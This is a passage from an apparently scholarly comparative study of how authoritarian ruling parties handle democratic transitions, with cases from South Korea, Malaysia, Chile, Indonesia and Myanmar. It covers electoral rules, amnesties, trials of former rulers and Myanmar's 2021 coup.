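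Chun and Roh could have conceded less without resorting to repression. They could, for instance, have offered a parliamentary system, which their party had been proposing and which would have suited it better. Repression would have meant sending soldiers against the middle class, against the wishes of South Korea's main ally, a year before the Olympic Games were due to open in Seoul.

Chun's side later claimed that Chun proposed the concession himself and had to persuade Roh, who doubted that he could win a direct election. Chun reportedly argued that Roh could win, especially if freeing Kim Dae-jung set him against the other opposition leader, Kim Young-sam. These accounts are self-serving, since they credit Chun with bringing democracy, and it suited Roh at the time to appear to be acting on his own. But it was plausible to expect both Kims to run, because they had been rivals since at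 least 1970.

Kim Young-sam and Kim Dae-jung both ran, and Roh won in December with 36.6 percent of the vote. The two Kims took 28 and 27 percent respectively, or 55 percent together. The new constitution, which the main parties had negotiated that autumn, did not provide for a second round in which the opposition could have united.

In May 1980 the same generals faced large protests against their rule. They extended martial law and sent paratroopers into the city of Gwangju, where soldiers killed at least 165 civilians and probably many more. Chun had no party then and no prospect of winning a free election. By 1987, when they conceded, he had a party and Roh was its presidential candidate. This is consistent with the idea that a party makes it easier to concede, but much else had changed too. The middle class was larger, the Americans were firmer, the Olympics were coming, and the memory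 of Gwangju had made another massacre more dangerous for those who ordered it.

South Korea's case suggests that a ruler doesn't need a strong party to concede, only a plausible way to win, which the divided opposition provided. The timing also fits Reuter's results, since Chun's party conceded six years after its founding, while the KMT had ruled Taiwan for nearly four decades before Chiang began to reform. Winning helped the generals less than they had hoped, since a court convicted both Chun and Roh in 1996.

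### Singapore's PAP and Malaysia's UMNO

The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed Singapore since 1959, and the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO) led every Malaysian government from independence in 1957 until 2018. Both had much the same assets as the KMT, including rapid economic growth, a large organisation and long experience of elections, but neither chose to give up the advantages that made its elections unfair.

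Singapore's votes are generally thought to be counted honestly. But the prime minister's office oversees the drawing of districts, most seats go to teams of candidates on a winner-takes-all basis, and PAP leaders have bankrupted opponents with defamation suits. The party had its worst result since independence in 2011, when it won 60 percent of the vote and 93 percent of the seats. In 2020 it won 61 percent of the vote and 89 percent of the seats.

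The second half of Kavasoglu's analysis excludes cases like this because it covers only regimes that changed. They count in the first half as evidence that strong parties last. Looking only at strong parties that gave up power, as in Taiwan, makes this seem more common than it is.

The PAP's leaders face almost no danger of overthrow, so by the earlier inequality, staying in power beats even a very safe election. They also believe Singapore's elections are already free, so they see nothing to concede. If a party will risk a fair contest only once it is losing ground, a party that governs well enough to stay popular may never do so.

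The form of government may matter too. Singapore and Malaysia have parliamentary systems, in which a government that controls the district boundaries can turn a modest share of the vote into a large majority of seats. Taiwan and South Korea had presidential systems, where drawing favorable boundaries didn't help once the president had to win a single national vote.

UMNO had much clearer warnings than the PAP. In 2008 its coalition lost the two-thirds majority that had let it amend the constitution at will. In 2013 it lost the popular vote by 47 to 51 percent but still took 60 percent of the seats. On Slater and Wong's account, it was then late, but perhaps not too late, for UMNO to trade fairer rules for a reputation as reformers. Prime Minister Najib Razak did the opposite. In 2015 he sacked his deputy, who had publicly criticised him over 1MDB, a state investment fund. American prosecutors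 allege that officials and their associates stole more than 4.5 billion dollars from the fund, and investigators traced hundreds of millions to Najib's bank accounts. In March 2018, weeks before the next election, his government pushed new district boundaries through parliament.

Najib seems to have expected to win. An Islamist party had left the opposition alliance and was splitting the vote against him, and most analysts predicted another victory. But his former deputy had joined forces with Mahathir Mohamad, who had led UMNO and the country for 22 years and now, at 92, led the opposition. UMNO's coalition lost the election on 9 May 2018, winning about a third of the vote and 79 of 222 seats.

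A strong party can mislead its leaders as well as reassure them. After decades of winning, with districts drawn in their favour, UMNO's leaders expected to keep winning. The defections of 2015 and 2016 were a sign of the kind of disunity that Kavasoglu thinks makes it harder for a ruler to control reform.

Najib also had more at stake than his party did. UMNO could expect to survive in opposition and return, whereas a new government was bound to investigate 1MDB. That may be why he would not risk fairer rules, although nobody has shown that this was his reasoning. He accepted the election result the next day. UMNO was back in government by the time a court sentenced him to twelve years in prison in July 2020.

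## Whether the party protected those who left

UMNO was back in government when a court convicted Najib Razak, so a party's recovery does not guarantee its former leader's freedom. A ruler thinking of giving up power has reason to ask whether the party will win votes, whether its members will keep their careers, and whether he will stay out of prison. Successor parties in Chile and Indonesia have lasted for decades, but in each country the answers to these three questions were quite different from one another.

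### The UDI before the 1988 plebiscite

Guzmán founded the UDI in September 1983, soon after losing much of his influence over Pinochet. Chile's economy had collapsed the year before, and from May 1983 protesters held large demonstrations every month. In August Pinochet appointed Sergio Onofre Jarpa, a politician from the old right, as interior minister and told him to open talks with the opposition. Jarpa pushed Guzmán's followers and the free-market economists known as the Chicago Boys out of senior posts.

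Loxton (2014), in *Authoritarian Inheritance and Conservative Party-Building in Latin America*, reconstructs the party's founding from interviews with its leaders. Fearing that the government would stop them, they kept their declaration of principles secret until a newspaper printed it. They also feared that military rule would be a "mere parenthesis" between two democratic governments of the kind they hated. They assumed that democracy would come sooner or later, and decided to look for votes among the poor, whom the Chilean right had mostly ignored. They set up a Slum Department for this, modelled on the methods of the Christian Democrats and the Communists, the two parties they most disliked.

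This is good evidence that people inside a dictatorship can prepare for elections years in advance. But they were civilians out of favour, and the generals decided whether to hold or cancel a transition.

Loxton concludes that the UDI was more loyal to the regime's project than to Pinochet. The project combined a free-market economy with "protected democracy", in which unelected bodies could overrule elected politicians. The party criticized Pinochet when he seemed to neglect this project. In 1986 it complained that he was slow to put the 1980 constitution into practice. The next year Guzmán called it "frankly incomprehensible" that the government was using emergency powers against Marxist parties instead of taking them to the Constitutional Tribunal.

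The UDI was not the reason Pinochet gave up the presidency. He expected to win the plebiscite of October 1988, but he got only 44 percent of the valid votes. The commander of the air force, Fernando Matthei, publicly acknowledged the defeat before the government did, and Pinochet could not count on the rest of the junta to help him overturn it. But he had much less to lose from defeat than most dictators do, because the constitution let him stay on as commander of the army.

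### The protections the regime left behind

Pinochet's government had begun to protect its people ten years earlier, in April 1978, when it decreed an amnesty for crimes committed since the coup of September 1973. Its agents had killed most of their victims in that period. Because the United States was pressing for a prosecution, the decree excluded the 1976 car bombing in Washington in which the secret police had killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean minister.

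The constitution protected the regime's policies as well as its people. *Origins of the Chilean Binominal Election System* (Pastor 2004) describes how its provisions worked together. Nine senators were appointed rather than elected. The president named two, the Supreme Court three, and the National Security Council four former commanders of the armed forces or the police. The outgoing regime oversaw the choice of the first nine. A former president who had governed for at least six years became a senator for life. An elected president could not dismiss the military commanders without the consent of the National Security Council, where the commanders had seats. Amending the constitution required three fifths of all the members of both houses, and two thirds for the chapters on the armed forces and the Council.

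After the plebiscite the opposition negotiated some changes, including an increase in the number of elected senators from 26 to 38. In return it accepted the rest of the constitution, which many of its leaders had called illegitimate.

The rule that gave each district two seats completed the design. Pastor shows that Arturo Marín, a lawyer who advised the government, proposed it in 1984 to a committee that included Guzmán, although many people assumed that the regime had invented it in a panic after losing the plebiscite. Marín blamed proportional representation for the collapse of Chilean democracy in 1973. But the junta didn't write the rule into law until May 1989, and when it settled the district boundaries, it knew how every precinct had voted in the plebiscite. The 20 least populated districts got 40 deputies, while the seven most populated, which had about as many people in total,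 got 14.

Guzmán was one of the first to benefit. In December 1989 he ran for the Senate in western Santiago, an opposition stronghold, after the UDI could find no one else willing to stand there. His main opponents belonged to the Concertación, the centre-left alliance that had defeated Pinochet in the plebiscite.

| Candidate | Ticket | Votes | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrés Zaldívar | Concertación | 408,227 | 31.3% | Elected |
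| Ricardo Lagos | Concertación | 399,721 | 30.6% | Not elected |
| Jaime Guzmán (UDI) | Right | 224,396 | 17.2% | Elected |
| Miguel Otero (National Renewal) | Right | 199,856 | 15.3% | Not elected |

The Concertación's ticket won 807,948 votes, which was short of double the right's 424,252 by about 40,600, or 3 percent of all votes cast. The right's seat went to Guzmán because he had beaten Otero, although Lagos had 175,325 more votes than Guzmán.

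Guzmán would have lost under this rule if he had run without an ally. Twice his own share is 34.4 percent, far below the Concertación's 61.9, so he needed Otero's votes. The UDI and National Renewal competed for the same supporters, but each had a strong reason to stay on a joint ticket.

Nationwide, the Concertación won both Senate seats in only three of 19 districts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chilean Opposition Scores More Victories in Congressional Vote*. It therefore held 22 of the 38 elected seats, but the nine appointed senators left it in the minority, 22 to 25.

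The appointed senators and the electoral rule each helped the right block constitutional amendments. Without the appointees, an amendment would have needed 23 of 38 senators, and the Concertación would have been one vote short. If Lagos had also won Guzmán's seat, it would have had exactly 23. Pastor cites simulations in which single-member districts would have given the Concertación all 19 Senate seats and 55 of the 60 in the lower house. Single-member districts are a harsh comparison, since a party that runs second everywhere wins no seats. Under proportional representation, the right, with about a third of the vote, might have been able to block the amendments that needed two thirds, but not those that needed three fifths.

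### Careers in the UDI

Guzmán had protected the regime's constitution more effectively than anyone else, but neither his party nor his Senate seat could protect him from assassination. On 1 April 1991, after he had served in the Senate for little more than a year, members of the Manuel Rodríguez Patriotic Front, a left-wing armed group, shot him dead as he left the Catholic University, where he taught.

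His murder helped the party a great deal. Deming (2020), in *The Strategic Foundations of Authoritarian Successor Parties*, found that former ministers, generals and mayors joined the UDI in the following months. By one estimate, they included as many as 150 current and former mayors appointed by the dictatorship. Deming could confirm about 60 from newspapers, which probably missed some in small towns.

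It seems odd that they joined just when membership had become dangerous. Deming argues that former officials gather in a successor party when they feel threatened, for example by trials, higher taxes or constitutional changes, and when the party has already shown that it will defend them at some cost to itself. National Renewal had voted for higher taxes and labour reforms in 1990, hoping to attract centrist voters, while the UDI had opposed both. Several new members gave this as their reason for choosing the UDI. Personal ambition may also have played a part, but the UDI made newcomers wait a year before holding leadership posts.

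National Renewal saw that it was losing the regime's supporters and moved to the right. In April 1991 the government proposed another package of constitutional reforms, and blocking them also became the dominant position in National Renewal. The UDI held only a small share of the seats at the time, so it may have helped keep the constitution intact mainly by pressuring its larger ally.

The UDI was very successful at keeping people from the regime in politics. Ten of the 14 deputies it elected in 1989 had been mayors appointed by the military, and every senator it elected in 1989, 1993 and 1997 had held a post under the dictatorship. Its share of the vote for the lower house rose from 9.8 percent in 1989 to 25.2 percent in 2001, when it became the largest party in the country. Companies also funded it.

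In the presidential election of 1999–2000, the UDI's Joaquín Lavín came within three points of beating Lagos, whom Guzmán had kept out of the Senate ten years earlier. *Una Fotografía del Momento Electoral* (Beyer and Hinzpeter 2022) puts the right's gain since the 1993 presidential election at about 17 points.

### Pinochet's own safety

Pinochet's position as army commander protected him better in the early 1990s than any party did. When Congress began to investigate suspicious cheques that the army had paid to his son, he confined all soldiers to barracks in December 1990, a step that had often come before a rebellion in Chile. When the matter came up again in May 1993, he stationed armed soldiers near the presidential palace. According to Deming, the investigating committee found strong evidence that Pinochet had known about the fraud, and officers also worked with their allies in Congress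 to keep his name out of its final report. One of his generals stayed on the telephone while the committee was drafting it.

Deming thinks friendly politicians made a coup less necessary, since the officers could get most of what they wanted without one. That is a real benefit to a new democracy, but in this case it also meant that Congress covered up the evidence against the head of the army.

Pinochet retired from the army in March 1998 and took his seat as senator for life, which gave him immunity from prosecution in Chile. In October British police arrested him in a London clinic at the request of a Spanish judge. Neither his Senate seat nor the 1978 amnesty had any force in a British court, and the UDI could do little except show its loyalty. Lavín visited him, and so did Cristián Labbé, a former officer whom the UDI had got elected as mayor of a wealthy district of Santiago. Labbé went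 14 times and had his district stop collecting the Spanish embassy's rubbish.

Pinochet's former opponents did the most to bring him home. The Concertación government, with a Socialist as foreign minister, argued that only Chilean courts should try him. The British home secretary released him in March 2000 because of his poor health.

By then the detention had weakened Pinochet at home. During his campaign, Lavín had begun to play down the dictatorship. He met relatives of people whom the regime had made disappear and said the courts had a right to investigate. In August 2000 the Supreme Court stripped Pinochet of his immunity. A judge charged him the next year, but the courts suspended the case because he had dementia, and he gave up his Senate seat in 2002. Judges later charged him in other cases. He died in December 2006 without a conviction, more because of his age and slow courts than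 because of the UDI.

His subordinates fared worse. Manuel Contreras, who had run the secret police, went to prison in 1995 for the murder of Letelier. At the end of the 1990s the courts found a way around the amnesty for other crimes. Judges reasoned that if a prisoner's body had never been found, the kidnapping was still going on, so the amnesty did not apply, because it covered only crimes up to March 1978. Congress never repealed the amnesty, but the UDI's votes could not stop judges from reading it differently. The courts have since convicted hundreds of former agents. In 2013 President Sebastián Piñera, whose government included the UDI, closed a comfortable military prison that held some of the most senior convicts and moved them to a less comfortable one.

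### The reforms of 2005 and 2015

In 2005 Congress abolished the appointed and lifelong senators and gave the president back the power to dismiss military commanders. The UDI voted for these changes after opposing them for most of the 1990s. It had much less to lose by then. The appointed senators had helped the right when Pinochet's regime picked them, but by 2005 presidents from the Concertación had been making appointments for fifteen years. One of those presidents, Eduardo Frei, already had a seat for life, and Lagos was about to qualify for one.

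An authoritarian enclave can therefore lose its defenders when their opponents learn to use it. This is reassuring for a new democracy, but it took fifteen years, during which two elected presidents failed to get the changes that voters had supported.

The two-seat rule still helped the right after 2005, and the UDI defended it for longer. Congress replaced it with proportional representation in 2015, after the centre-left had won large majorities in both houses. Most of the UDI voted against the change. The 1980 constitution, heavily amended, is still in force because voters rejected replacements in 2022 and 2023.

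### José Antonio Kast and the UDI after 2025

José Antonio Kast, the current president of Chile, is a former UDI politician. His brother Miguel was one of the Chicago Boys and served Pinochet as a minister and as president of the central bank. Kast himself joined Guzmán's movement as a student at the Catholic University and campaigned for Pinochet in the 1988 plebiscite. He was a deputy from 2002 to 2018 but left the UDI in 2016, complaining that it had drifted from its principles, and founded the Republican Party in 2019.

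In the first round of the November 2025 presidential election, the UDI's candidate, Evelyn Matthei, came fifth with about 12 percent. Her father was the air force commander who had acknowledged Pinochet's defeat. Kast got about twice her share and won the December run-off with 58 percent. The Republicans won 31 of the 155 seats in the lower house and the UDI won 18, down from 37 of 120 in 2009.

The UDI supported Kast in the run-off and joined his government. His first cabinet included a UDI politician as interior minister and two lawyers who had defended Pinochet. Kast has publicly said he finds it hard to believe the accusations against Miguel Krassnoff, a former secret police officer who is serving hundreds of years in prison for crimes against the regime's opponents.

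The Republican Party is not a successor party on Loxton's definition, because its founder was a student during the dictatorship and created the party almost thirty years after the transition. In the interview with Gultasli, Loxton called such parties "authoritarian nostalgia parties", which did not grow directly out of the old regime but make longing for it central to their appeal. He mentioned Chile as a country where young people who never lived under dictatorship idealise it.

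The UDI's members and ideas have done better than the party itself. The UDI trained a president and kept his kind of politics respectable for three decades, but has now lost much of its support to him. Guzmán probably would not have minded much, if Loxton is right that he cared more about the project than about any organisation or person.

### Golkar and the fall of Suharto

Suharto had a much larger party than Pinochet. The army had set up Golkar in 1964 as an alliance of occupational groups to compete with the communists. Under Suharto, it won all six elections from 1971 to 1997, each time with more than 60 percent of the vote. Civil servants had to support it, and the other two legal parties could not organise in the villages. Suharto chaired a board of trustees that could overrule the party's elected leaders.

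Golkar turned against Suharto when he needed help. Its members helped re-elect him for a seventh term in March 1998, during the Asian financial crisis. In May the security forces shot dead four students at a university in Jakarta, and more than a thousand people died in the riots that followed. On 18 May Harmoko, the speaker of parliament and Golkar's chairman, asked Suharto to resign. Two days later fourteen ministers refused to serve in a new cabinet. Suharto resigned on 21 May, and his vice president, B.J. Habibie, took over.

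Akbar Tandjung was one of the fourteen ministers. In July he became Golkar's chairman with Habibie's support, defeating a retired general backed by other former officers and Suharto's children. Tandjung abolished the board of trustees, apologised for the party's mistakes and called it "New Golkar". The general and his supporters left to start their own party. Habibie, meanwhile, had promised free elections.

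Slater and Wong admit that Indonesia is their most controversial case. They point out that party leaders decided to democratise, although the army had been central to the dictatorship. This fairly describes Habibie and Tandjung, but not Suharto, who had given up power before anyone offered free elections.

In June 1999 Golkar came second with 22 percent of the vote, behind the party of the main opposition leader, Megawati Sukarnoputri. It did badly on much of Java, where many voters blamed it for the dictatorship, and well on the outer islands, where it still had officials and local notables in almost every district. This did not help Habibie, who withdrew after the assembly that then elected the president rejected the report on his time in office, with some of Golkar's own members voting against him. He lost the presidency after seventeen months but kept his freedom. Indonesians came to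 remember him as the man who let them vote, and he had a state funeral when he died in 2019.

The armed forces held seats in parliament without having to win votes. They had 75 in the last parliament under Suharto and 38 of 500 in the one that sat from 1999. Constitutional amendments abolished these seats from 2004. By then officers had other protection, including the army's own businesses and a network of commands that reached down to the villages. A special court tried 18 people for the violence in East Timor in 1999, when militias backed by the army killed more than a thousand people after a vote for independence. Judges acquitted the defendants at trial or overturned their convictions on appeal.

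Golkar protected Tandjung rather well. A court convicted him in 2002 of misusing money from the state food agency and sentenced him to three years in prison. He remained speaker of parliament and chairman of the party while he appealed, and the Supreme Court acquitted him in February 2004. In April Golkar won the most votes in the legislative election, with almost 22 percent. Its presidential candidate, Wiranto, who had commanded the armed forces during the violence in East Timor, then lost. In December Jusuf Kalla, the newly elected vice president, took the chairmanship from Tandjung because the party's politicians wanted a leader who could bring them into the government.

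The party has nearly always been in government. Slater and Wong noted in 2012 that it had been central to every coalition since 1999. It spent about two years in opposition after 2014, then joined the governing coalition. In 2024 it won about 15 percent of the vote and supported Prabowo Subianto, who won the presidency. At the start of 2026 it had several ministers, including its chairman, Bahlil Lahadalia, the energy minister. But it has never elected a president of its own.

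Prabowo shows how far Suharto's people have spread beyond Golkar. He was a general and Suharto's son-in-law, and the army discharged him in 1998 after his soldiers kidnapped activists. He sought Golkar's presidential nomination in 2004, failed, and founded his own party in 2008.

### The case against Suharto

Suharto never stood trial, but Golkar seems to deserve little of the credit. On the day Suharto resigned, Wiranto promised that the armed forces would protect the safety and honour of former presidents and their families. In November 1998 the country's highest assembly, in which Golkar still had a majority, passed a decree that called for action against corruption and mentioned Suharto by name. Habibie's attorney general investigated him and dropped the case in October 1999 for lack of evidence. A leaked recording of a telephone call between Habibie and the attorney general had already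 suggested that they were not very serious about the investigation.

The next attorney general reopened the case, although he was a Golkar politician. In 2000 prosecutors accused Suharto of diverting more than half a billion dollars through charitable foundations. Judges ruled that September that he was too ill to stand trial. In 2006 prosecutors dropped the criminal case, and Suharto died two years later. His son Tommy did go to prison, for ordering the murder of a judge who had convicted him of corruption.

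Suharto's illness was the official reason for closing the case, and most of the judges and prosecutors owed their careers to him. Golkar's fifth of the seats may have made the government less eager to pursue the case, but Golkar officials acted on both sides of it.

The party did more for Suharto's name after his death. In September 2024, at the request of Golkar's members, the assembly agreed that the reference to Suharto in its 1998 decree would no longer have effect. Golkar then supported a proposal to make him a national hero, and Prabowo granted him the title on 10 November 2025, despite protests from the families of the regime's victims. The award came 27 years after Suharto's fall, from a president who had been his son-in-law and had his own reasons to want it. A ruler who cared about his place in history might value this, but it would not have helped Suharto in court.

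### Trials under the party's own heirs in South Korea

South Korea went further than Indonesia, since the successors of Chun and Roh put them on trial. Their Democratic Justice Party lost its majority in the legislative election of April 1988, soon after Roh became president. The opposition used its majority to hold televised hearings on Chun's rule. Roh did not protect Chun, who apologised on television that November, handed over some of his property and withdrew to a remote Buddhist temple for two years.

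In 1990, Roh merged his party with those of two opposition politicians, including Kim Young-sam, to regain a majority. Kim won the presidency for the party in 1992, and many of its politicians kept their seats. But its leader was now a man who had spent much of the dictatorship under house arrest or banned from politics.

Kim was slow to prosecute the generals. In July 1995 prosecutors declined to charge them with seizing power, arguing in effect that courts could not judge a coup that had succeeded. In October an opposition legislator revealed that Roh had kept a huge secret fund while in office, which Roh admitted. People began to ask whether some of this money had paid for Kim's campaign. Defending the generals had become more dangerous for Kim than prosecuting them, and he called for a special law that would allow trials for the coup and for the killings in Gwangju. His party changed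 its name a few months before the next legislative election.

In August 1996 a court sentenced Chun to death and Roh to 22 and a half years in prison. Higher courts reduced the sentences to life and 17 years. Kim Young-sam pardoned both men in December 1997, near the end of his term, after they had spent about two years in prison. The president-elect, Kim Dae-jung, agreed to the pardon, although a military court had sentenced him to death in 1980, when Chun held power. The pardon was more an act of reconciliation by former enemies than a favour from Chun and Roh's party.

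### Pardons in Panama and an amnesty in Suriname

Successor parties sometimes use their power to free their own people. After Panama's Democratic Revolutionary Party (PRD) regained the presidency in 1994, its government pardoned more than 200 former officials, but not Manuel Noriega, the dictator most of them had served under. Noriega was then in prison in Florida for drug trafficking, and Panamanian courts convicted him in his absence of murdering opponents. He returned to Panama as a prisoner in 2011 and died in custody in 2017.

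Panama's PRD has held the presidency three times since the 1989 US invasion but had little interest in protecting Noriega. Its appeal to voters depended on blaming him, so clearing his name would have hurt it. A party that has to blame someone for the past is likely to blame the last ruler, who is also the person whose consent to a transition it would have been useful to secure.

Dési Bouterse of Suriname was in a better position, because he led his party himself. He had taken power in a coup in 1980, and in December 1982 his soldiers killed 15 prominent opponents. He founded the National Democratic Party in 1987, as the country was returning to elections. A court began to try him for the killings in 2007, and parliament elected him president in 2010. In 2012 his allies in parliament passed an amnesty that covered the killings, and the trial stopped.

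The judges resumed the trial a few years later, refusing to accept that parliament could end it with an amnesty. The amnesty had delayed Bouterse's conviction by some years, but in November 2019 the judges sentenced him to 20 years while he was still president. He lost the election the next year, and in December 2023 his final appeal failed. He went into hiding and was still there when he died on Christmas Eve 2024. Seven months later his party was back in office, with Jennifer Geerlings-Simons as president.

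### Ríos Montt's seat in Congress

In Guatemala, Ríos Montt's immunity ended with his term in Congress in January 2012. Prosecutors charged him with genocide within two weeks. After the Constitutional Court threw out his conviction in 2013, a new trial began but did not finish, because doctors found that he had dementia. He died in 2018 without a final verdict. Pinochet and Suharto also avoided one because of old age.

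He had avoided trial even while out of Congress from 2004 to 2008, after an unsuccessful run for president, so his seat had not been his only protection. Survivors had already filed complaints against him in Guatemala, and a Spanish judge ordered his arrest in 2006, but Guatemalan prosecutors did not bring the case to trial. In 2007 he won another seat, which gave him four more years of immunity. By the time he lost that seat, Guatemala had a new attorney general, Claudia Paz y Paz, who was determined to try crimes from the civil war. His party could give him immunity only while it won votes, and it collapsed just as he began to need that immunity.

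## What happens when voters reject the party

Ríos Montt could do nothing when voters deserted his party, because he had not commanded soldiers for nearly thirty years. Myanmar's generals still had an army when their Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP) lost two national elections by enormous margins. The army accepted the first defeat, in 2015, and responded to the second with a coup in February 2021.

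### The USDP and the 2008 constitution

The generals had lost an election before, in 1990, when the National League for Democracy (NLD), led by Aung San Suu Kyi, won by a landslide and the party the army favoured took only a handful of seats. They ignored the result and kept power. Clapp's *Myanmar* describes the next twenty years as a period of detailed planning for a kind of democracy that would admit some opposition but keep many of the old structures.

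Part of the plan was a mass organisation, the Union Solidarity and Development Association, which the army founded in 1993. According to New Mandala's *Is a weak USDP good for Myanmar?*, the regime paid to extend it throughout the country while repressing the NLD. The association also became known for violence. In May 2003 a mob that included some of its members attacked Suu Kyi's convoy and killed dozens of people. In 2010 Prime Minister Thein Sein and other newly retired officers founded the USDP, which took over the association's offices and assets.

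Myanmar's generals had also written a constitution, which they put to a referendum in May 2008, a week after a cyclone killed more than 100,000 people. They claimed that over 90 percent of voters approved it. The constitution reserves a quarter of parliament, 166 of 664 seats, for serving officers, which lets them veto amendments. The army also controls the ministries of defence, home affairs and border affairs, and through home affairs it controls the police.

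Parliament chooses the president. The elected members of each house nominate one candidate, the army officers in parliament nominate a third, and then all members vote. With the officers' 166 votes, the army needed only 167 of the 498 elected members, about a third, to get the president it wanted. Michaels (2026), in *War by other means*, thinks the generals assumed that any party they backed could secure those 167 votes, alone or with allies.

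Senior General Than Shwe, who had ruled since 1992, retired in 2011 and divided his powers. Thein Sein became president, and Min Aung Hlaing became commander-in-chief, reportedly because he seemed weak enough to control. Few dictators have left office so safely. Than Shwe lived undisturbed even after the NLD came to power, so his safety did not depend on the USDP continuing to win elections.

### Thein Sein's government

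The USDP easily won the first election under the constitution, in November 2010. Suu Kyi was under house arrest, the NLD boycotted the vote, and the USDP took 388 seats, about 78 percent of the elected seats.

Thein Sein's government went further with reforms than most people expected. It freed political prisoners, relaxed controls on the press and signed ceasefires with most of the country's ethnic armed groups. Armed clashes fell by 80 percent, according to data that Michaels cites. Western governments eased their sanctions.

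Michaels attributes some of the reform to what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which someone hired to serve another's interests starts to pursue his own. The USDP's leaders were former generals, but as politicians they gained more by building up the party than by obeying the army. Shwe Mann, who had ranked third in the old regime, retired from the army expecting to become president. He became speaker of the lower house instead and used the post to compete with Thein Sein. In June 2015 he supported a bill that would have limited the army's power over the constitution. The bill failed, and that August his rivals removed him as party chairman while security forces surrounded the party's headquarters.

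Although the army could remove a party leader it distrusted, it could not make voters like the party. The NLD had won 43 of the 45 seats in the 2012 by-elections.

### The defeats of 2015 and 2020

In November 2015 the USDP won 41 seats and the NLD won 390, according to IDE-JETRO's *The 2015 Myanmar General Election*. In 2020 the USDP won 33 and the NLD won 396, according to the official results reported in Eleven Media's *Union Election Commission finally announces 2020 election result, NLD win 396 seats*. The table compares the size of the army's bloc with the size it needed to choose a president.

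| Election | USDP seats | Army's reserved seats | Together | Majority of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 388 | 166 | 554 | 333 |
| 2015 | 41 | 166 | 207 | 333 |
| 2020 | 33 | 166 | 199 | 333 |
| 2025–26 | about 340 | 166 | about 506 | 294 |

(The first three majorities assume a full parliament. Fighting stopped the vote in 22 seats in 2020, which lowered the majority needed that year to 322.)

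The voting system made the defeats worse. The USDP won about 28 percent of the vote in 2015, which would have given it about 140 seats under proportional representation. The army would then have needed fewer than thirty more seats from allied parties to choose the president. Myanmar's generals had instead kept winner-takes-all voting, which suits a party that expects to come first, whereas Pinochet's advisers had drafted a rule that favoured whoever came second.

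After the 2015 defeat, Thein Sein and Min Aung Hlaing promised to respect the result, and the NLD took office in early 2016. The constitution barred Suu Kyi from the presidency because her sons are foreign citizens, so her party created the post of state counsellor for her, and she led the government in that role.

According to Michaels, Myanmar's army benefited from its party's defeat. It kept its weapons, its ministries and its companies, MEHL and MEC, while the NLD took the blame for the economy. The country imported more than twice the volume of arms between 2011 and 2020 as in the previous decade. In 2017 the army drove about 750,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Two years later, the NLD's leader, Suu Kyi, rather than the army chief, Min Aung Hlaing, went to The Hague to defend Myanmar against a charge of genocide. Guarantees that did not depend on votes had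 protected the army, which supports the view that such guarantees matter more than a party.

In the November 2020 election, the NLD won 288 of the 291 seats in the seven regions where the Burman majority mostly lives, according to *Myanmar’s Democratic Balancing Act*. The USDP won the other three and 30 more in the ethnic states. Crisis Group called the USDP's defeat "even more humiliating" than the one in 2015. There had been some reason to expect the NLD to lose ground, because growth had slowed and the government had neither ended the ethnic conflicts nor reformed the constitution.

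The USDP refused to recognise the result and demanded a new election, which the election commission rejected. The party also went to the Supreme Court, and the army took up its complaint. On 1 February 2021, hours before the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers arrested Suu Kyi and President Win Myint. Myint Swe, a retired general whom the army had nominated as vice president, became acting president, declared a state of emergency and handed power to Min Aung Hlaing.

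### Why the army took power back

Min Aung Hlaing said the army acted because of "terrible fraud in the voter lists" (Irish Examiner, *Election watchdog says no credible proof of Myanmar election fraud*). The Asian Network for Free Elections, which had observed the vote, could not check the lists because the law denied it access. But it saw no credible evidence of massive irregularities, and it concluded in *Democracy Under Attack* (2021) that the results were "by and large, representative of the will of the people". Carter Center (2020) observers also found that voters had been able to express their will freely. Errors in the lists could hardly explain a lead of more than 360 seats.

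The simplest explanation for the 2021 coup in Myanmar is that the USDP could not win elections, which was the one thing the army needed it to do. A 2019 New Mandala article had warned that a weak USDP was dangerous. The party was so small that the officers in parliament were in effect the main opposition, and the NLD dealt directly with the army instead of with a party that had to win votes. The article compared Myanmar to Mali, where a weak successor party and armed conflict had accompanied repeated changes of regime. It suggested that foreign donors help the USDP develop its own programme and base. That might have helped, but it would have taken a long time, because Burman voters had been rejecting the army's parties since 1990.

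One objection is that the army had already accepted a defeat almost as bad in 2015. The USDP lost only eight more seats in 2020, and the officers' 166 seats, their veto and their ministries did not depend on the party's result. But the generals' expectations had probably changed. After 2015 they could assume that voters had wanted a change and would tire of the NLD, as voters usually tire of governments. A second landslide, after a mediocre term, made that hard to believe. In the exit inequality, their estimate of the party's chance of winning had fallen close to zero. Myanmar's army could also reverse its decision to leave at any time, and the generals expected, wrongly, that doing so would do them little harm.

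Min Aung Hlaing's prospects help explain the timing of the coup. He was due to reach the retirement age for commanders, 65, in July 2021, and many observers believed he wanted to be president. He could have taken the office legally with 167 friendly elected members of parliament, but he had only 33. UN investigators had also said in 2018 that he should face prosecution for genocide, so he had reason to fear losing the army's protection.

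I doubt that fear of prison was the main thing, though.

Min Aung Hlaing was more likely to lose his office than his freedom. The NLD had shown no interest in trying generals, Suu Kyi had defended Myanmar in The Hague, and his predecessor, Than Shwe, had retired quietly.

Min Aung Hlaing's ambition doesn't explain why the other generals went along with him. According to Michaels, senior commanders did not remove him after the coup, even though he presided over some of the worst defeats in the army's history, because they feared damaging the army's cohesion and the authority of his post. Officers with those fears might also follow a commander into a coup that mainly benefits him. What he had done with power by 2026 does not prove what he planned in January 2021.

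The third explanation is that the generals feared for the constitution. In 2020 the NLD proposed to reduce the army's share of parliamentary seats in stages and to make amendments easier. The officers in parliament voted the proposals down, and they could have done so again after any election. But the NLD had already got around the constitution without amending it, by making Suu Kyi state counsellor. It could also use presidential powers that the generals had written with a friendly president in mind. The army wanted martial law in Rakhine State, where it was fighting an ethnic Rakhine force, but only the president could grant it, and the NLD's president did not.

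These were real irritations, but they had not affected the army's command or its money. After the coup the generals kept the constitution and held their next election under it, so they evidently still thought it served them. Fear of change seems the weakest of the three explanations on its own. The party's failure closed the legal route to the presidency for the commander, who wanted the office and was running out of time. If the USDP had won a third of the elected seats in 2020, he might well have become president without a coup.

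### The elections of 2025–26

The coup started a civil war that has killed nearly 93,000 people and displaced more than 3.6 million, according to Connor's *Myanmar Coup Leader Min Aung Hlaing Elected President*. Resistance fighters killed hundreds of USDP members and officials early in the war. But the party also became more useful to the army, because it ran local administration in contested areas, raised militias and supplied tens of thousands of conscripts.

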